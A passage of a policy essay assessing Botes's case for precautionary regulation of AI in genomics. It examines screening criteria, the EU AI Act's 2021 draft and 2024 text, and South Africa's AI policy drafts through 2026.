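- The search may benefit participants, and telling them the results affects their right to decide what they learn about themselves.
- The university controls the data and the software, and participants cannot check either, so there is a power asymmetry.
- Botes reports that researchers, clinicians and bioethicists still disagree about when to look for such findings and how to return them.
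- She also reports that researchers recontact participants case by case, so results may reach only those who are easy to find, or only while the money lasts. That is a distributional issue.

The system does not breach any concentration threshold. Whether it violates human rights in general depends mostly on consent. If participants agreed to further searches and could refuse the results, it probably does not violate them.

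A score of twelve out of fourteen suggests that the system needs attention but doesn't show what kind. Stirling's headings are more useful here, especially since Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold let regulators send different aspects of one case to different procedures at the same time. The university can measure the system's error rate on known variants through ordinary risk assessment. The system's performance in unstudied groups needs precautionary appraisal. Whether to contact relatives is a matter for public deliberation, in which participants should have a say.

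The regulator would also have many options short of a ban. In his 2016 chapter, Stirling lists stronger standards, containment, licensing, monitoring, labelling, liability rules and compensation schemes. Applied to the university's system, they might look like this:

| Measure | What the regulator could require |
|---|---|
| Standards | A second laboratory confirms each finding before anyone contacts the participant |
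| Containment | The university starts with 500 genomes and a few genes for which good treatment exists |
| Licensing | Only approved institutions run such searches, and they must renew their approval |
| Monitoring | The university records false alarms, missed variants and later operations, separately for each population group |
| Labelling | Each report names the populations on which the developer tested the system |
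| Liability | The law states whether the developer or the university pays if an error causes harm |
| Compensation | A fund pays injured participants without making them prove negligence |

Confirmation by a second laboratory would be the most effective measure against the 98 false alarms, because it would catch them before anyone has surgery. It would not find variants that the system missed or show whether a real variant will ever cause disease. Monitoring would help with both problems, but slowly.

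### How often would harmless applications trigger the list?

A screen is useful only if it lets most harmless cases through. If one triggered criterion is enough for precaution, and a harmless application has an independent 10% chance of triggering each of the fourteen, then about 77% of harmless applications (1 − 0.9^14) would trigger at least one. With a 5% chance for each criterion, the figure is about 51%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often applications trigger the criteria.

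For the list to catch only 10% of harmless applications, each criterion could be falsely triggered by only about 0.75% of them. That seems unachievable for criteria as broad as "ethical, legal and social concerns".

The 77% is probably too high for a given rate, because it assumes the criteria are independent when they overlap. A program with poor data is also likely to make unreliable predictions, so the same applications would tend to trigger several criteria together. But 10% is too low a rate for some criteria. If benefit counts as a trigger, nearly every application worth building would trigger the list, including a harmless program that detects mislabelled blood samples.

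Requiring more criteria to be triggered before applying precaution would reduce false alarms. Under the same assumptions, about 16% of harmless applications would trigger three or more. But counting treats all criteria as equally important, so an application with one grave danger could pass while another with three minor problems would not.

Botes did not originate the rule that meeting one criterion is enough to apply precaution. Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold also send a threat to precautionary appraisal if it meets any one of their criteria for scientific uncertainty. Their criteria are narrower, and their team tested the approach on organic chemicals. The team calibrated a series of filters with data on historical chemicals, and the filters then completely separated economically important, high-volume chemicals from those named in the Montreal, Kyoto and Stockholm agreements on ozone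 depletion, greenhouse gases and persistent pollutants.

This is good evidence that screening can work, but it comes from chemicals whose history was already known, and the filters may do less well with new ones. Chemists can also measure how long a substance persists in the environment, but there is no agreed way to measure a power asymmetry. Botes reports no comparable test of her criteria. One could apply them to older genetic tests whose effects are known and see which criteria separate the harmful tests from the rest.

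### A possible repair

Botes could fairly reply that she offers the criteria only as an example, since she writes that they "may, for example, be used", and that precaution need not mean a ban. If a trigger leads only to a closer look, a false alarm does much less harm than it would if it kept a useful program off the market. But Stirling thinks that a full precautionary appraisal of every case would take a prohibitive amount of evidence, time and money, and he recommends screening for that reason. A screen that flagged 77% of harmless applications would do little to reduce that burden.

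The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) offers a better starting point. It allows the principle to be used only when someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation could not determine the risk with sufficient certainty. A benefit or a power asymmetry alone would not be enough. The program that detects mislabelled samples would not normally qualify for precaution, but the search of stored genomes still would, because it could lead to needless surgery and data on some groups are lacking.

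The European Commission then sets conditions for whatever measure follows:

- It must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, which means considering less restrictive alternatives and not aiming for zero risk.
- It must treat comparable cases alike.
- It must be consistent with measures in similar areas where the data are complete.
- It must rest on an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.
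- It must be open to review as the science develops.
- It must be capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

If confirmation by a second laboratory gives enough protection, proportionality favours requiring it over banning the university's search. Equal treatment means that the AI system should not face stricter rules than a human geneticist who does the same search with the same error rate. Review allows the regulator to lift a restriction, such as a limit of 500 genomes, once monitoring shows that the system works in the groups that lacked data. The university or the developer would have to collect that evidence. The regulator considers benefits when comparing the options, which is a better place for them than Botes's list of triggers.

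Proportionality is harder to apply when nobody knows the size of the risk. Wang (2025), in *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks*, recommends precaution for emerging biotechnology and wants the strength of each measure to match the level of risk, which a regulator may not know. The Commission avoids part of this difficulty by tying proportionality to the level of protection a society has chosen, a political decision that does not depend on an exact probability.

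The Commission's conditions do not replace everything in Botes's list. They concern dangers to the environment and to human, animal and plant health, so they would have to be extended to cover discrimination or the loss of genetic privacy, two of her main concerns. Regulators would also have to judge what counts as "sufficient certainty". The Commission treats precaution mainly as part of managing risks, whereas Stirling thinks it should also change how experts assess them. A regulator could use the Commission's two conditions to decide whether a case qualifies, Stirling's headings to choose the procedure, and Botes's criteria on rights, bias and secondary findings as a checklist of harms to look for.

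## The European AI Act and the recommendations for South Africa

Botes recommends precaution partly because she thinks the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 would regulate too much harmless technology and still miss important dangers.

### Her case against the draft

Botes describes the AI Act as a law with three levels of risk. It bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, places technical, monitoring and transparency duties on high-risk systems, and encourages voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Her main complaint is about the definition of AI. The draft covered any software that used a technique listed in an annex and produced outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by people. The list included machine learning, systems based on logic or stored knowledge, and statistical approaches. She thinks this definition is so broad that even a pocket calculator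 might count as AI, so harmless technologies would face strict rules and spread more slowly. She adds that an overarching AI law would compete with other laws on software and might contradict them.

The calculator example comes from *AI or More?* (2021), an Oxford Law Blogs post by Raimond Dufour and three other lawyers and legal scholars. They warned that Europe could become a laughing stock by passing calculators off as AI.

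A pocket calculator would probably have fallen outside the draft's definition, because the draft covered only software and a pocket calculator does its arithmetic in fixed circuits. A comment in a 2021 Council of the EU paper raised the opposite problem, that the definition might miss AI systems built purely in hardware. A calculator app that fits a line through data points is a better example, since it is software and uses a statistical method.

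Even so, the app would have faced no compulsory duties, because the duties depended on the level of risk and the app would have been at the lowest level. The definition determined only whether the law applied. Botes writes that the definition would "inevitably" subject most technologies using the listed techniques to stringent rules, but this contradicts her description of the low-risk level.

The broad definition of AI mattered for simple programs with serious uses. A polygenic risk score multiplies the number of copies a person has of each variant by a weight, then adds up the results. Someone with one copy of a variant weighted 0.2 and two copies of a variant weighted 0.1 scores 0.4. A pocket calculator can do that sum, but the weights come from statistical analysis, so medical software that computed the score would probably have counted as AI and might have been high-risk. That seems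 like the right policy, because wrong weights are just as dangerous when the arithmetic is simple.

### Her description and the 2021 text

Botes's count of three risk levels is defensible. The European Commission's explanation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), also distinguishes unacceptable risk, high risk, and low or minimal risk. But the draft had separate transparency duties for systems such as chatbots, and commentators often treat these as a fourth level. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, counts four levels in the adopted Act (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal). Botes's conclusion also mentions systems with a "moderate" risk, a level found in neither the draft nor her own list.

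She also says that a system can move to a lower risk level once an organisation has reduced its risks by the prescribed methods. The 2021 text contained no such rule. A system's level depended on its intended use, so a high-risk system stayed high-risk even after its developer had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, as required before sale. For example, the developer of a cancer test would have kept all the same duties after cutting the test's error rate from 5% to 1%. If the test had moved to a lower level, the developer would no longer have had to keep running the safety programme that reduced the errors.

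Her claim that the draft does not deal with "damages that may occur when applying AI to health care" is harder to judge. If she means harm to patients, she is wrong. The first recital, quoted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), lists a high level of protection of health among the law's aims. The draft also classed AI in medical devices and diagnostic tests as high-risk whenever product-safety law required an independent body to check the product. It required developers of such systems to allow for human oversight and to make the output clear enough for users to interpret, which partly addresses her complaint about opaque decisions.

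Botes is right if she means compensation, because the draft gave injured patients no right to claim it. The European Commission had proposed separate liability rules for AI in September 2022, about a month before she submitted her manuscript, but she does not mention them. She is also right that the draft had no rules specifically for genomics.

### What the adopted Act changed

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, a year after Botes's article appeared. These are the changes that bear on her argument:

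| Subject | Draft of April 2021 | AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software that uses a listed technique and produces outputs for objectives set by people | A machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs |
| List of techniques | Annex I | Removed |
| Medical and genetic-testing software | High-risk if product-safety law requires an independent check | Essentially the same rule |
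| Scientific research | No general exemption | Exemption for systems developed and used solely for research |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | No special rules | Separate duties, heavier for the most powerful models |

The new definition largely excludes calculators. A recital explains that it should not cover systems that only carry out operations by rules that people have written. The polygenic score is a borderline case because a computer works out the weights from data, but the finished program may only add them up.

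EU law on diagnostics places human genetic tests in the second-highest of its four classes, which normally requires an independent check. A company's AI program for diagnosing patients from their DNA will therefore usually be high-risk under the AI Act. Hassan and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that the Act classifies genomic AI applications as high-risk. A pure research tool is exempt, and a program that a hospital builds for its own patients may fall outside the high-risk group, since diagnostics law often lets hospitals use their own tests without an independent check.

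Under the research exemption, a university can use an AI system to study the causes of kidney disease without following the AI Act. The exemption probably ends if the university then uses the system to warn participants about secondary findings, such as heart disease, because research is no longer the only purpose. Botes expects a duty to search for such findings, which could bring researchers under the kind of law she criticises.

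The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
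| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices and genetic tests | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

So in December 2026 there is no experience of how the high-risk duties work for genetic tests.

### Which objections survive

Botes's most important objection, that risk-based regulation cannot handle uncertainty, still partly applies to the adopted Act. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and as Stirling argued, that calculation fails when nobody knows the probability. But regulators do not have to calculate a probability to decide whether a genetic test is high-risk, because legislators decided this in advance for whole groups of products. The manufacturer must test, document and monitor its system even if nobody has shown that such systems injure patients. In this respect, the Act works like a weak form of precaution. It also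 lets authorities act against a system that follows every rule but turns out to be dangerous, as the 2021 draft did.

Lists fixed in advance are less useful for regulating technologies that nobody foresaw. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after Botes submitted her manuscript, and legislators then had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. This is good evidence for her view that laws should cover technologies not yet known. The chapter presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Nobody knows the probability of a disaster from such a model, so the legislators used a measurable sign of its power instead. A risk-based law can therefore include precautionary rules, though in this case legislators added them only after an unexpected product appeared.

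Her worry about competing laws has also held up fairly well. A company that sells an AI diagnostic test must satisfy both the AI Act and the law on diagnostics. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to medical devices and diagnostics, and that AI rules be set through the laws on those products instead.

Outside the Act, a revised EU directive on product liability now partly addresses compensation. It treats software as a product and lets people injured by a defect claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not discrimination. The European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

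Botes's objection about the burden on harmless technology is her weakest. The draft Act imposed no compulsory duties on most low-risk software, and the Act imposes none now. Her objection is relevant only to harmless products in a high-risk group, such as a genetic test that can hardly injure anyone but still needs an independent check.

### The three recommendations

Botes asks South Africa to learn from the EU's mistakes. She recommends that any legislation should:

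1. regulate technologies in general, including those not yet known, instead of only AI or machine learning;
2. incorporate the precautionary principle, much as laws around the world now incorporate consent;
3. include non-digital technologies that may threaten fundamental rights, such as certain biotechnologies.

The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with her criticism of the draft AI Act. She calls it "extremely undesirable" to regulate a broad range of unspecified technologies, then recommends a law that would cover even more of them, including technologies that don't exist yet and so can't be specified. The third recommendation widens the scope again, and a law that broad would also compete with more existing laws than an AI act would.

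The tension comes from the blog post she cites. Dufour and his co-authors also complained that the draft was too broad and proposed to broaden it further, into a "Technology Regulation" for all digital technology. Their proposal was coherent because they kept the risk levels, so a calculator could fall under the law without anyone having to do anything. Botes adopts the wide scope but replaces the risk levels with precaution. Her screening criteria would therefore have to separate harmless products from dangerous ones, and they are currently too broad to do so.

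Another of her sources supports the risk-based approach. She quotes a 2014 statement in which the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities, said that a risk-based approach should consider every potential adverse effect, including effects on society. A lawmaker could adopt this wider view of risk without giving up risk levels.

The best way to reconcile her positions is to read her as objecting to laws that depend on a list of techniques. Suppose one company calculates a cancer risk score with a neural network and another uses a simple formula. If both scores are wrong for African patients, both may lead to needless operations, so regulating only the first makes little sense. On this reading, a law can have a wide scope as long as it sets narrow conditions for intervention. If its duties depend on what a product may do to people, it can cover both programs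 and still leave calculators alone.

Her comparison with consent supports this reading. Lawmakers put consent requirements into separate laws on medical treatment, research and personal data, adapted to each subject, and did not need a single consent act for all technologies. They could do the same with precaution, using a common definition to prevent the uncoordinated regulation she worries about. This would be less ambitious than one law for all technologies, but it would create fewer conflicts with existing laws.

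The second recommendation, to put precaution into legislation, seems to conflict with Botes's argument that legislation is too slow to protect people from urgent harms and that precaution allows a prompt response. The two are compatible if the law gives a regulator the power to act before the evidence is complete. The EU's 2002 food law does this by letting authorities take provisional measures when a scientific assessment finds a possible harmful effect but uncertainty remains. Authorities must review these measures within a reasonable time.

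South Africa could add a similar power to its Medicines and Related Substances Act, which already includes software in its definition of a medical device. The regulator could then, for example, restrict a genetic program for a year while the developer tests it on local patients. Parliament would not have to settle a general definition of technology first.

The third recommendation is easiest to defend when applied to genome editing. A badly edited embryo may grow into a person with a serious disease whether or not AI chose where to cut the DNA, so a law limited to AI would miss much of the danger. But a threat to "fundamental rights" is a vague test for which technologies the law should cover, since almost any technology can threaten some right. UNESCO's standard of plausible and morally unacceptable harm would be more useful.

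### South African policy since 2023

When Botes wrote, South Africa had no formal AI policy and no AI bill before Parliament. In August 2024 the government produced the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024), a step towards a full policy. According to the OECD, the framework has twelve pillars, including talent, digital infrastructure, ethical guidelines and transparency.

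The full draft followed on 10 April 2026, in the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). Contrary to Botes's central point, it adopted a risk-based approach. It drew partly on the EU AI Act and provided for dealing with unacceptable risks first, then high-risk uses, then the rest. The precautionary principle does not appear in the policy's text.

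Some of its proposals are still precautionary. It called for AI development that serves future generations, "built-in safety brakes" in critical systems, and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI when liability is hard to determine. It also suggested different regulatory thresholds for highly capable models whose risks are unpredictable. But it did not explain how much evidence of possible harm would justify a restriction, which a precautionary rule must specify.

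The draft did not follow her other two recommendations either. It called its approach "technology-neutral", but elsewhere explained that this meant not prescribing particular technologies or suppliers. It remained a policy on AI, with no rules for biotechnology. It defined AI as a multidisciplinary field that draws on subjects from computer science to philosophy and biology, which would have been even less useful to a court than the EU's 2021 definition. This matters less in a policy than in a law, and the department said it had left some wording open so that it could consult experts.

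The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft after 16 days. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that he withdrew it on 26 April because its reference list contained fictitious sources. The news outlet News24 had discovered the fictitious sources, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), and the formal withdrawal was published in the Government Gazette of 12 June.

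Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that a new version of the AI policy is due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. In late November, officials told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new text. The committee's members were considering a dedicated AI act, according to Whitehead (2026) in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. As of December 2026, South Africa has neither a finished AI policy nor an AI act, so Botes's recommendations could still influence both.

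Botes advised South Africa to adopt the precautionary principle soon, partly because Europe, the country's biggest trading partner, supports it. But South African companies that sell AI systems in the EU must follow the AI Act, so the same concern for trade now also favours rules similar to the Act's.

### Botes's 2025 editorial

In July 2025 Botes and the business director Gabrielle Lobban published an editorial on telehealth in a South African medical journal. They criticised the 2024 framework for offering no concrete plan for health care, and argued that unclear rules hold back innovation and investment. They called for a national strategy on AI in health and a central digital health authority to harmonise regulation and certify new products. The editorial does not mention the precautionary principle.

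Botes's emphasis changed considerably in two years. In 2023 she wanted a law that covered technologies in general and warned against regulating them sector by sector, but by 2025 she wanted a strategy for one sector. In the article she worried mostly about irreversible harm, while in the editorial she focuses on the consequences of inaction, such as continuing inequality in health care and missed investment.

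This doesn't show that she has abandoned precaution, since a short editorial on telehealth has little room for legal theory, and a strategy for health care could operate under a broader law. A central authority could also apply the screening criteria in the 2023 article, which does not specify who should do so. When certifying health software, the authority could require local tests if the evidence is uncertain and remove the requirement once the results are good.

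Botes and Lobban take Malta as their model. It has a central digital innovation authority and a voluntary scheme for certifying new technology. Malta has about 570,000 people, so its institutions may not transfer easily to South Africa, whose population is more than a hundred times as large. Malta is also in the EU, so its voluntary scheme operates alongside the binding AI Act.
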